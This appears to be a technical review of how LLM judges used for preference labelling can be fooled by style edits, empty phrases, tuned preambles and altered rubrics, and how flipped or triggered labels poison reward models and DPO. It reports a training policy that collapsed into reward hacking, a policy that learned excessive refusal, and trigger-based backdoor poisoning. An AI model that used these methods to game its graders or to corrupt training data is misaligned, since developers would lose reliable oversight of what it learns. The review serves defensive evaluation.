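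These figures don't measure how often labels are wrong, because the benchmarks don't include a human ruling on whether the edited answer or the reference was better. A changed verdict may have replaced a right one or a wrong one. Yang and colleagues also began their scoring tests with answers from GPT-4.1-mini, a capable model, to separate the effect of style from gains in quality. Success on an objective question therefore means that presentation affected the judge's view of a decent answer, not that a false answer beat a true one. To measure how often false answers win, a developer would have to run the same edits on answers known to be wrong.

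### Different judges, different weaknesses

Yang and colleagues measured 18 features of style and used a regression to estimate how each one affected each judge's score with the others held constant. All five judges gave higher scores to answers that were longer or used more italics. They disagreed on other features, such as special characters, which raised scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B but lowered them from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Even the preference for length isn't universal, since the judge for CantoneseLLM v2 usually favored plainer answers.

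The researchers then showed answers that had fooled one judge to the other judges, and found low success rates. Answers tuned on Qwen3-235B fooled other judges comparatively often, but Qwen3-235B was hard to fool with answers tuned on other judges. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest to fool this way. The researchers suggest that models trained on Qwen's output may have inherited its preferences. This is a guess, but if it is right, it would give developers a reason to ask what data a judge was trained on.

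Poor transfer between judges means an attacker gains a lot from knowing which judge will label the data, and a developer can't rely on results published for a different judge. None of the five judges labelled the data for LLM-jp-4 or CantoneseLLM v2.

A comparison with JudgeDeceiver, which computes its text from the judge's weights, suggests that style edits may also work better against judges that reason before they answer. Yang and colleagues gave JudgeDeceiver 600 optimisation steps and BITE 25 queries. BITE gained more on Llama 3 8B (1.48 against 1.00) and slightly less on Qwen3-8B (1.91 against 2.00), although the paper describes BITE as better overall. On a small version of DeepSeek-R1, BITE gained 2.00 and JudgeDeceiver gained nothing. JudgeDeceiver optimises for the first words of the judge's reply, which in a reasoning model begin a chain of reasoning rather than give the verdict.

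### Whether the edits really preserve the meaning

The claim that BITE changes only style is weaker than the similarity ratings suggest. The authority edit adds a reference to a book that doesn't exist, and its similarity rating of 0.717 reflects this new false statement. A judge that rewards the edit has missed a fabrication, which is a serious fault but a different one from favoring a cheerful tone.

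The bandwagon edit rates 0.940, yet the sample text that Yang and colleagues gave their editing model includes a claim that most previous evaluators gave the answer full marks. That claim is aimed at the grader, not a chatbot user, so it hardly counts as ordinary wording even though it contains no instruction. The paper gives success rates only for all the edits combined, so we can't separate the effect of ordinary style from the effect of invented books or claims about other evaluators.

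The remaining edits raise a different problem because they can make an answer better or worse without changing its meaning. Headings may help a reader find a step in long instructions. Rewriting a condolence letter as structured data would preserve its content but ruin the letter. GPT-5 gave both the JSON and verbosity edits a perfect 1.000, but it was rating similarity, and a preference judge is supposed to rate quality. The researchers' second check has the same limit. It compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and the average similarity between the first and final versions was above 0.9.

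This makes the one-pass rewrite hard to interpret. If it made the answer clearer, as instructed, the judge may have been right to change its verdict, and the 28% to 54% would partly measure good judging. To find out, a developer needs people to compare both versions without knowing which is the original and say which they prefer. This can be done for a few dozen of the answers that changed a verdict. If readers see no difference in quality but the judge does, the judge is biased. It also makes sense to test invented citations and claims of approval separately from the other edits, because a developer can deal with them differently.

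### Short phrases that pass for answers

Testing a judge with a phrase that has no content avoids the question of quality. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such phrases when a training run collapsed into reward hacking. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only a few words of the kind that introduce a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

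The researchers then deliberately tested ten such responses. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were generic openings in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The judge received a question, the correct reference answer and one of these responses, and had to label the response correct or incorrect. It should have labeled all of them incorrect. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of questions on which it labeled the response correct.

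| Judge | Average FPR, ten responses on five benchmarks | Highest single FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Omni-Judge and General-Verifier failed badly even though they were trained specifically to check answers. Failure rates also varied widely between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on a set of general-knowledge questions, but accepted it 57.7% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems.

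Ordinary accuracy checks would have missed these errors. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). GPT-4o scored 0.90. Model size did not reliably predict the FPR either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the FPR was lowest for the smallest model, which agreed with people hardly more than chance. It was higher at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

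A fixed list of ten phrases will also miss others that fool the judge. Zhao and colleagues searched for text similar in meaning to their existing phrases, and one result fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of a set of primary-school arithmetic problems.

### What happens when the phrase joins a wrong answer

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looked for many more phrases and tested them both ways, as replacements for the answer and as additions to it. They took strings of one to seven tokens that a language model would itself be likely to write, on the grounds that a policy in training could stumble on them. Their judges answer yes or no, and the verdict depends on one number,

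$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

where $z_{\text{No}}$ and $z_{\text{Yes}}$ are the raw scores that the judge gives to the two words as the start of its reply. It rejects the answer if $F$ is above zero and accepts it if $F$ is below. A string works if it pushes $F$ across zero.

Here the FPR covers only wrong answers that the judge had rejected before the change. When the strings replaced the whole answer, the FPR exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four question sets. The exceptions were Llama 3.2 3B on one set (69%) and Qwen2.5-7B on another (79%).

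The headline figure counts an answer as vulnerable if any string in the pool gets it accepted, and some pools held hundreds of strings. For Llama 3.3 70B on the mathematics set, the single most effective string worked on 32.7% of questions. The best ten covered 61.5%, the best seventy 71.0%, and all 936 covered 99.85%. Across all the judges and sets with enough data, the median for one string was 30.3%. An attacker who must choose one phrase in advance should expect roughly the single-string figures. A policy in training makes thousands of attempts, so the full-pool figure may be a better guide to what it could find.

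To test additions, Li and colleagues gave the judge a definite wrong answer. They took the correct answer to a different question, put it in a plausible closing sentence, and added one string at the end.

| Judge | FPR when a string replaces the answer | FPR when a string follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 49% to 99.8% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69% to 100% | 27.5% |
| General-purpose Qwen and Gemma judges | 79% to 100% | At most 23% |
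| Qwen2.5-RLVR, a specialised checker | 2% to 11% | 0% |

The middle column gives the range over the four question sets, and the last column gives the average. Both count an answer as a success for the attacker if any string in the pool worked. The pool for Omni-Judge held about 830 strings, so a single added phrase would succeed less often. Even with this advantage for the attacker, most judges usually rejected answers that contained a visible mistake.

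Many of the strings weren't ordinary wording. Some contained the special markers that separate speakers in a chat, or imitated the headings of the judge's own form. Li and colleagues removed every string with these features and repeated the replacement test on strings discovered with other model families. Omni-Judge's FPR fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so its weakness came almost entirely from markers and headings. Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Qwen3-30B accepted one everyday word of assent as the entire answer on between 50% and 87% of questions, depending on the set.

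The two studies also report very different results for Omni-Judge. Zhao and colleagues found that one of their ten phrases fooled it on 54.1% of a set of general-knowledge questions. Li and colleagues used the same phrases and questions and got 0.34%, even though they counted a question if any of the ten phrases worked. Differences in the prompt or in how the verdict was read could explain the gap. Either way, a test is informative only if it uses the same prompt and settings that the developer will use for labelling.

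These false positive rates don't measure how often preference labels flip. Li and colleagues excluded preference ranking from their study, and the judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests checked answers against a reference, which most preference judges don't have. If a yes-or-no judge accepts both a bad answer and a good one, the two tie and there is no preference to record. To flip the label in a direct comparison, an empty phrase would have to beat a real answer, and neither study tested that. The closest evidence is a small test in which a 70-billion-parameter model scored 100 rejected responses from RewardBench, a benchmark made of preference pairs, on a scale from 1 to 5. Strings found with a 3-billion-parameter model raised the share scoring 4 or more from 37.7% to 80.9%, but the test didn't compare the new scores with those of the chosen responses.

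### Teaching a model to write for the judge

The methods so far alter an answer after a model has written it. A supplier could instead change how its model writes. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, did this with preambles, which are extra instructions that the model reads before the user's question. They trained a small model to write a preamble for each question. A second model, whose parameters stayed fixed, read the preamble and answered the question, and a judge's score for the answer served as the preamble writer's reward. The judge saw the answer without the preamble, and no phrase had been added to the answer.

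The training questions came from UltraFeedback, and the test used MT-Bench, which has 160 questions in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding. The judge was Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that gave scores from 1 to 10. Each figure in the table is an average of five runs.

| Model answering | No attack | Longer answer | Claimed approval | Invented citation | Tuned preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
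| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.31 | 7.32 | 7.40 | 7.93 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 7.86 | 7.85 | 7.91 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 7.89 | 8.02 | 8.00 | 8.22 |

The middle three columns show edits that closely resemble BITE's verbosity, bandwagon and authority edits, but were made once and without feedback. They moved the average by between −0.17 and +0.11, about as much as it varies between runs, so exploiting a known bias once in a standard way may do very little. The contrast with BITE fits the earlier finding that it owes much of its success to trying many edits and keeping the best, although the two studies used different judges and starting answers.

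The tuned preambles raised scores by an average of 0.64, 0.35 and 0.16 points. The largest gain was for the model the researchers had used to tune the training settings, and the smallest was about twice the variation between runs. In a pipeline with LLM-jp-4's 2-point rule, an average shift of this size would seldom reverse a preference pair by itself. It could more often determine which of several good answers ranks first, and therefore which supplier's style the policy learns to imitate.

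For Command R7B, Alazraki and colleagues also checked whether the answers had improved. On mathematics and reasoning questions, where the scores had risen most and the judge had access to the correct answer, accuracy was 0.25 both with and without the preambles. The preambles had changed the layout, so that the reasoning was set out in paragraphs under explanatory headings. The researchers think the layout alone may account for the higher scores. Three-quarters of these solutions were wrong, though some readers would call the new layout a real improvement in the correct ones.

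Unlike BITE's edited answers, the preambles transferred fairly well. When Command R7B wrote the answers, the preambles raised the average score given by GPT-3.5, a judge not used in their training, from 7.58 to 8.07. Preambles trained for one answering model usually helped the others too, though those trained for Llama 3.1 70B added only 0.11 to Command R7B's score. The preambles may transfer better because BITE fits a single answer to a single judge, while the preamble writer learns from many questions what a judge tends to score highly. However, GPT-3.5 was the only unseen judge, and it is several generations old.

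## Checking changes to the rubric, and what they did to trained models

Rewording the rubric can affect every pair the judge labels, whereas rewording an answer affects only the comparisons that include it. Developers often edit a rubric for good reasons, such as to stop the judge from rewarding padding. A sensible developer tests the new version on a benchmark, a fixed set of pairs with trusted labels, and adopts it if the judge agrees with those labels about as often as before. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding and colleagues produced rubrics that passed this test but made the judge's labels worse on other kinds of prompt. They then used those labels for DPO and traced the errors into the trained policy.

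### What counts as drift

Ding and colleagues call the effect rubric-induced preference drift. It involves two sets of preference pairs: the benchmark, and a target domain, which is some other kind of prompt that the judge will also label. Let $A_{\text{bench}}(\mathcal{R})$ be the share of benchmark pairs on which the judge, working under rubric $\mathcal{R}$, picks the same response as the reference labels, and let $A_{\text{target}}(\mathcal{R})$ be the same share for the target domain. Replacing the original rubric $\mathcal{R}_0$ with a new rubric $\mathcal{R}_1$ causes drift if

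$$A_{\text{bench}}(\mathcal{R}_1) \ge A_{\text{bench}}(\mathcal{R}_0) - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad A_{\text{target}}(\mathcal{R}_1) < A_{\text{target}}(\mathcal{R}_0)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. In words, agreement holds up on the benchmark, where the developer is looking, and falls on the target domain, where the developer isn't.

The editor in this study can rewrite nearly all of the judge's instructions, including the criteria, their relative importance and how to settle close calls. The editor can't change the judge's parameters, the prompts, the responses or the reference labels. The edited instructions must still present both answers and require the judge to choose one, with no ties.

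However, the editor knows a great deal. They have 1,000 labelled pairs from each domain to work with and another 1,000 from each for choosing the final version. (The researchers kept a further 1,000 from each for the reported results.) An employee of the company building the dataset might have all this, but someone editing a template shared between projects would usually have to guess the target domain.

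### How far agreement fell

The study uses five preference datasets. For helpfulness, the benchmark was UltraFeedback, and the targets were two categories of prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. For harmlessness, the researchers used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and two other safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and RMB. They describe the reference labels as human annotations, although UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4.

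Qwen3-14B was the judge, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rubrics. The researchers then gave the finished rubrics to two other judges without further changes.

| Benchmark | Target | Benchmark agreement, Qwen3-14B | Target agreement, Qwen3-14B | Target fall, Gemma 3 27B | Target fall, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Arena, real-world questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 5.2 points | 7.0 points |
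| UltraFeedback | Arena, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 2.1 points | 4.9 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 21.7 points | 18.8 points |
| Helpful and Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 3.2 points | 3.9 points |

With Qwen3-14B, agreement on the target fell by up to 9.5 points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. In three of the four rows, it ended within five points of 50%, the agreement expected from guessing. The judge was already a weak labeller under the original rubric, disagreeing with Arena's voters on 38% of real-world questions. The 9.5-point fall is a net figure, equivalent to losing 95 more correct verdicts than the judge gained on 1,000 pairs, so the number of verdicts that changed could be much larger.

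The benchmark results did not show that the judge had gotten worse on other data, and sometimes they improved. The new rubric raised Gemma 3 27B's agreement on PKU-SafeRLHF from 59.7% to 68.2%, a gain most developers would welcome, but lowered its agreement on RMB by more than 20 points.

The 27.9-point fall is unusual. Ding and colleagues ran three more combinations with Qwen3-14B, in which agreement fell by 3.9, 3.2 and 1.6 points. The smallest fall came from swapping the roles of the two datasets that produced the largest, making RMB the benchmark and PKU-SafeRLHF the target. The median fall across all seven combinations is 4.6 points. Each measured agreement has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the smallest falls may be noise.

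The researchers also repeated the rubric editing with Gemma 3 12B as the judge, and tested the resulting rubrics on three judges. Target agreement fell in all twelve cases, by between 1.1 and 21.0 points. The researchers describe the harmlessness results here as weaker and mixed, but this is partly because they measure drift by the gap between benchmark and target. On RMB, the judges initially did better on the target than on the benchmark, so a large fall on the target narrowed the gap.

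### Whether it could happen by accident

Any rubric tuned to one dataset may do worse on another, with no bad intent. To separate this from deliberate drift, Ding and colleagues ran the same automated editing with the target removed from its objective, so that it aimed only at better benchmark agreement. With Qwen3-14B, target agreement fell by 1.5 points on real-world questions, 0.9 on creative writing and 4.7 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On RMB it rose by 2.4 points. Ordinary tuning therefore did some damage, but mostly far less than editing aimed at the target. The exception is PKU-SafeRLHF, where it accounts for about two-thirds of the 7.1-point fall. (The paper also says that every method chose its final rubric using results from both domains. If that includes this control, even these figures overstate the accidental damage.)

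In another comparison, a model followed general guidelines to write variants of the original rubric, and the researchers picked one from up to 30 candidates. Performance on real-world questions fell by 4.7 points with that variant. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that drift can arise without adversarial editing. But they already had the target results when they chose the variant, so the drift wasn't clearly accidental.

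*When Rubrics Backfire*, apparently a conference version of the same study, presents drift as a failure mode of natural-looking refinements and doesn't use the language of attack. That framing fits the drops of a few points, but it fits the 27.9-point drop less well because the researchers got that result by looking for rubrics that would do badly on the target.

A reviewer reading the new rubrics would probably have approved them. Ding and colleagues showed people and two language models each new rubric beside the original, unlabelled and in random order. The models consistently preferred the new rubrics, and the people favoured them too. However, each comparison had only 30 evaluations, so a rubric had to win at least 21 before chance became an unlikely explanation. One of the two models, DeepSeek-V3, had written the new rubrics. The new rubrics may also look better because they are longer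 and more organised than the original helpfulness rubric, which is a single paragraph. Still, reading a rubric is a poor way to check a change, because the damage came from how the criteria traded off against one another on particular prompts, which is hard to see from the text.

### Training policies on the new labels

For the DPO stage, Ding and colleagues took 20,000 existing preference pairs from each domain and had Qwen3-14B label them twice, once under the original rubric and once under the new one. They did this for real-world questions and for the combination of Helpful and Harmless with PKU-SafeRLHF, but not for the combination with the 27.9-point fall. They trained models of about 2 and 8 billion parameters for one pass over the data. For harmlessness, they used versions without the usual safety training so that an existing tendency to refuse wouldn't hide the effect.

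The researchers trained each model under three regimes: benchmark pairs only, target pairs only, and both together. They then gave the policies 1,000 new prompts from each domain, drew four answers per prompt, and kept the one that a separate reward model scored highest. DeepSeek-V3 compared the kept answers. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter policy trained under the new rubric beat the one trained under the original, with ties counting as half a win. If changing the rubric had made no difference, the figures would be close to 50%.

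| Training pairs | Test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

All eight figures are below 50% by more than sampling error can explain. Separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, gave similar results on the target prompts, with win rates around 40%. Policies trained under the original rubric improved on the starting model, while those trained under the new one often performed the same as it or worse.

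In the first row, the judge agreed with the reference on benchmark pairs slightly more often under the new rubric than under the old one, yet the policy trained on those pairs alone still lost. This is possible because a judge can be equally accurate under two rubrics but wrong about different pairs. On 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the judge made 272 errors under the original rubric and 268 under the new one. The two sets of labels would differ on only 4 pairs if all 268 errors were also among the original 272, but on 540 if the errors didn't overlap at all. When the changed labels all favour the same trait, DPO can learn that trait, even if half the changes were correct.

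Training on both domains didn't reliably help, and Ding and colleagues conclude that mixing in benchmark data is not enough to counteract the bias. Their experiment doesn't quite test that, because the judge labelled the benchmark pairs under the new rubric too, leaving no labels from the original one in the mixture. Adding pairs with sound labels might work better.

The scoring also gave an advantage to the helpfulness policy trained under the original rubric, because DeepSeek-V3 compared the policies using instructions that matched that rubric almost word for word, including its list of qualities to reward. For harmlessness, DeepSeek-V3's instructions gave weight to following harmless requests, so a policy could lose for refusing too much as well as for being unsafe. The reward models are a more independent check, and they also favoured the policies trained under the original rubric. The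 direction of the result looks solid, but the exact win rates depend on the judge.

### How a taste for short answers reached the policy

The change in helpfulness is easiest to see in answer length. The original rubric's criteria include depth, creativity and level of detail. The rubric that caused the 9.5-point fall drops all three and adds concision. It also penalizes material the user didn't ask for, and if two answers are nearly equal, the shorter one wins. Many people would defend each of these changes, especially if they have read a lot of padded chatbot answers.

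A rule for near-ties can matter more than it seems to, because capable models often write answers of similar quality, and a pairwise judge that has to pick a winner may use the rule often.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a technical question and wants a short answer. The judge chose the more complete response under the original rubric but a minimal, less informative one under the new rubric, which swapped the chosen and rejected responses. After DPO on labels like this, the policy gave one-token answers even when the question needed a brief explanation.

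The developer wanted concise answers but got a policy that left out necessary explanations. A pairwise label can record that the shorter answer won, but not how short an answer should be. The new rubric may not have been wrong in this example, since the user did ask for something short. "Accuracy" on the Arena data means agreement with the site's voters, and a developer may reasonably think those voters prefer answers that are too long.

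Something similar happened with harmlessness. In one example, a user asked the model whether it cheats at games. One response said no and explained that cheating is unfair, and the other just said no. The original rubric gives credit for setting clear boundaries, and under it the judge preferred the response with the explanation. The new rubric favours engaging less with the premise, and under it the judge preferred the bare denial, although both responses were harmless. The trained policy then refused harmless requests too often. A similar criterion may explain the large fall on RMB. The rubric used there ranks a plain refusal of a harmful request above one that explains the objection or suggests a lawful alternative. If RMB's labels usually favour the fuller refusal, the judge would get many of those pairs wrong.

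### Examples, voting and a second benchmark

Ding and colleagues tried three common safeguards on the judge. They added two or four examples of correct verdicts to its prompt, none from the target domain. They took a majority vote among Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek-V3. They also required the new rubric to hold up on two benchmarks instead of one. The table shows how many points target agreement remained below that of Qwen3-14B under the original rubric.

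| Target | No safeguard | Examples in the prompt | Vote of three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Arena, creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Examples helped little, even though the table uses whichever number of examples worked better. With Gemma 3 27B, they raised agreement on RMB from 60.5% to 67.8%, but two examples lowered agreement on real-world questions from 58.3% to 51.2%.

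Voting recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It works when judges make different mistakes, but these three used the same rubric. On RMB they agreed with the reference 54.7%, 60.5% and 54.3% of the time, and their majority vote agreed 56.9% of the time, barely above the average. Even if their errors had been independent, the majority would have reached only about 60%, because voting adds little when judges are this close to chance. The baseline may also make voting look more effective than it was. The fair comparison is with the same three judges voting under the original rubric, and they might have done better than Qwen3-14B alone. Voting may be more useful against wording planted in answers, because Yang and colleagues found that answers tuned to fool one judge seldom fooled another.

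The second benchmark was the most useful safeguard in three of the four cases. In the fourth, it missed the rubric that lowered the score on RMB by 27.9 points. Qwen3-14B's agreement on the safety section of RewardBench rose from 86.9% to 89.2% with that rubric, so a developer who checked both benchmarks would have seen two improvements. The results in the other three cases may also be optimistic, because the researchers applied the second benchmark to rubrics they had already produced and didn't test an editor who knew about it and worked around it.

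### Testing the rubric on the data it will label

None of these safeguards uses pairs from the target domain, which is where the errors are. Developers should validate a rubric change on the data the judge will label. A benchmark can still catch a rubric that is bad everywhere, but passing it is weak evidence that the rubric works on other kinds of prompts.

Checking a rubric change needn't take much human labour. The developer draws a random sample of pairs from each source in the planned dataset and runs the judge on them under both rubrics. Pairs that get the same verdict under both can't affect the difference in accuracy, so people need to read only the pairs whose verdict changed. These readers should be people whose preferences the developer wants the model to learn, and they should choose the better response without knowing which rubric favoured it. If they side with the old rubric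 clearly more often than with the new one, the change has made the labels worse.

If a quarter of the verdicts change, a sample of about 200 pairs gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 9.5 points, and people have to read only the 50 or so pairs whose verdicts changed. Detecting a fall of 4.6 points takes about 900 pairs, with people reading about 230 of them. Each source needs its own sample, because a fall confined to creative writing could disappear in an average over the whole dataset.

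Results from policies trained only on benchmark pairs suggest that the pairs whose winner changed are worth checking even if people agree with each rubric equally often. A developer can compare the length, formatting and refusal rate of the new and old winners. If the new winner is the shorter response in nine of every ten changed pairs, the policy will probably learn to write shorter answers, and the developer can decide whether to accept that before labelling the other 100,000 pairs.

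## Estimating what wrong labels do to reward models and DPO

Dataset builders who have tested how often wording flips a judge's verdict also need to know how those flips would affect a model trained on the labels. The damage depends less on how many labels are wrong than on what the wrong ones have in common. Random errors mostly cancel out, but if the errors all favour one style, they add up and the model learns that style.

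### From a flip rate to a number of wrong labels

Take a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs in which one supplier's model wrote one of the two responses in 6,000. A sound judge would pick the supplier's response in 3,000 of those pairs and reject it in the other 3,000. The supplier then adopts some benign wording that flips 40% of its losses. That makes 1,200 label flips, or 2% of the dataset. In general,

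$$\text{label flips} = N \times s \times (1 - w) \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $s$ is the share that contain a response from the supplier, $w$ is the share of those that the supplier would win from a sound judge, and $f$ is the share of its losses that the wording flips. A developer who recorded which model wrote each response can count $N$ and $s$. Finding $w$ takes human readers and a sample of the supplier's pairs, and $f$ comes from testing the judge on the losing answers with and without the wording.

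The 40% figure is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a single rewrite changed 28% to 54% of verdicts, though some of those changes may have been correct. Most judges are harder to sway when a response has visible mistakes, so the true $f$ is likely to be higher where the two responses are close in quality. A dataset with many near-ties is therefore more vulnerable than one that pairs strong answers with weak ones.

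### Scattered flips and flips that share a style

Suppose people prefer correct answers to incorrect ones 80% of the time, and 2% of all labels flip at random. The correct answer then wins 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 78.8%, of the recorded comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns a gap between the two answers' scores equal to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of comparisons the correct answer wins. The flipped labels shrink this gap from 1.39 to 1.31, but the model still ranks correct answers higher.

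If the same 1,200 flips all favor the supplier, its wins rise from 3,000 to 4,200, or from 50% to 70%, and the learned gap between responses with and without its style goes from 0 to 0.85. The supplier's responses were on average as good as their rivals, so the flips account for the whole gap. A gap this large overturns any comparison that the rival response would otherwise win less than 70% of the time.

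| Share of the supplier's losses that flip | Wrong labels | Supplier's win rate | Learned gap for its style | Learned gap for a true 80% preference, if as many labels flip at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.39 |
| 5% | 150 (0.25%) | 52.5% | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 300 (0.5%) | 55% | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| 20% | 600 (1%) | 60% | 0.41 | 1.35 |
| 40% | 1,200 (2%) | 70% | 0.85 | 1.31 |

Policy training can magnify the gap. The ideal policy for the RLHF objective, which DPO also aims at, multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$ compared with the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the supplier's style by about 4,800, so a model that used the style in one answer in a thousand would use it in about five out of six. Real training normally stops well short of that ideal, so this estimate is closer to an upper limit than a prediction.

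Random flips do so little because they mostly cancel out. Among the supplier's 6,000 pairs, flipping a random 2% of the labels turns about 60 losses into wins and about 60 wins into losses. Chance might leave the supplier a few dozen wins ahead or behind, whereas the 1,200 one-sided flips leave it 2,400 ahead.

A more general version of this argument underlies *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, which treats the reward as a weighted sum of $n$ features of the text. Let $\phi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, $\theta_i$ the probability that the label favours the first response, and $r$ the weights. Minimising the usual loss leads to weights that satisfy

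$$\sum_i \phi_i\,\sigma(r \cdot \phi_i) = \sum_i \phi_i\,\theta_i$$

The labels appear only on the right side of the equation, as $n$ totals, one for each feature. Two sets of labels with the same totals therefore produce the same preferences, even if many of the individual labels differ. Flipping a random 2% of the labels moves every total 4% of the way towards the value it would have if there were no preference. When the flips favour the same style, their effects add up in the total for that style.

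An attack on a narrow subject can therefore require very few wrong labels. If the supplier's responses appear in only 600 pairs, all about one brand, the same wording flips 120 labels. That is 0.2% of the dataset, but the win rate within those pairs is still 70%. With fewer examples, the model may not learn the pattern as well.

The reward model also isn't given the supplier's name, so it has to recognise the style from the text. If another 6,000 pairs contain the same style without any flips, the combined win rate is 60% and the gap falls to 0.41. A distinctive style helps the attacker because fewer unflipped pairs share it, but it is also easier for an auditor to find.

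Discarding doubtful pairs can make the problem worse. Suppose the wording also makes the verdict depend on the order of the responses in another 600 pairs that the supplier should have lost, and the developer drops them. This adds no wrong labels, but it removes only losses, so the supplier now has 4,200 wins and 1,200 losses. Its win rate rises to 78%, and the gap rises to 1.25.

### Why accuracy on clean pairs barely moves

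In this example, a developer who tests the reward model on correctly labelled pairs from the same sources would see accuracy fall by less than 5 percentage points. The supplier's style appears in a tenth of the pairs, and it can cause a wrong ranking only in the half of those where the supplier's response is worse. Some of these will still be ranked correctly because the other response is much better.

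An early experiment, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), found even less change. It used models that are now several generations old, but it tracked the poison's effect from the reward model to the policy. The attacker wanted a language model to mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative tone. The attack added 2,000 poisoned pairs (4.6%) to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and 3,500 (1%) to a larger set drawn from Reddit.

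Some of the added pairs ranked a response with the desired mention above an ordinary rejected response. Others trained the reward model to give lower scores to mentions in the opposite tone. The table compares results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained with and without the added pairs, averaged over six subjects and both tones.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | How often the reward model prefers the attacker's response to the original chosen one |
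|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 71.8% → 71.8% | 22% → 88% |
| Reddit | 72.6% → 72.7% | 65% → 90% |

The reward models were not trained on the comparison in the last column. On the Reddit data, the clean reward model already preferred the attacker's responses, probably because a capable language model had written them, so the poisoning had a smaller effect there than the 90% suggests.

To train the policy, Baumgärtner and colleagues had an 11-billion-parameter model write 32 answers per prompt, trained it on the answer the reward model scored highest, and repeated this twice more. They counted an attack as successful if the share of top-scoring answers with the desired mention kept rising and reached at least 10%. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of subject, tone and dataset. On the Helpful and Harmless data, positive mentions reached at least 95% for all six subjects. Negative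 mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or below.

These results overstate what wrong labels can do alone, because Baumgärtner and colleagues also added the attacker's responses to the supervised fine-tuning data. When they used a clean reward model to select from the poisoned model's answers, it picked few answers with a mention until most of them contained one. Someone attacking a judge could get both effects if the developer also fine-tunes on the chosen responses, since a flipped label turns the attacker's text into a chosen response. The study left out AI feedback, so no LLM judge labelled these pairs.

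### How much a shared feature reduces the number of flips

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison between scattered and concentrated flips. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO on 42,537 pairs about harmlessness, and reversed some of the labels to make the models harmful. In one kind of attack, they also added a trigger to the end of each poisoned prompt. The trigger marked every poisoned pair and no clean pair, much as the supplier's style marks the flipped pairs in the worked example.

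They chose which pairs to reverse either at random or by first training a clean model and picking the pairs whose labels it had learned most firmly. The table gives GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B was with the trigger present after five passes over the data.

| Share of labels reversed, all with the trigger | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen with a clean model |
|---|---|---|
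| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, had as much effect as poisoning 4% chosen at random. Attacks without the trigger needed far more poisoned data. On Mistral 7B, reversing 25% of the labels, chosen with a clean model, had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random. Reversing half the labels at random turns them into coin tosses, so a model could learn nothing from that preference data.

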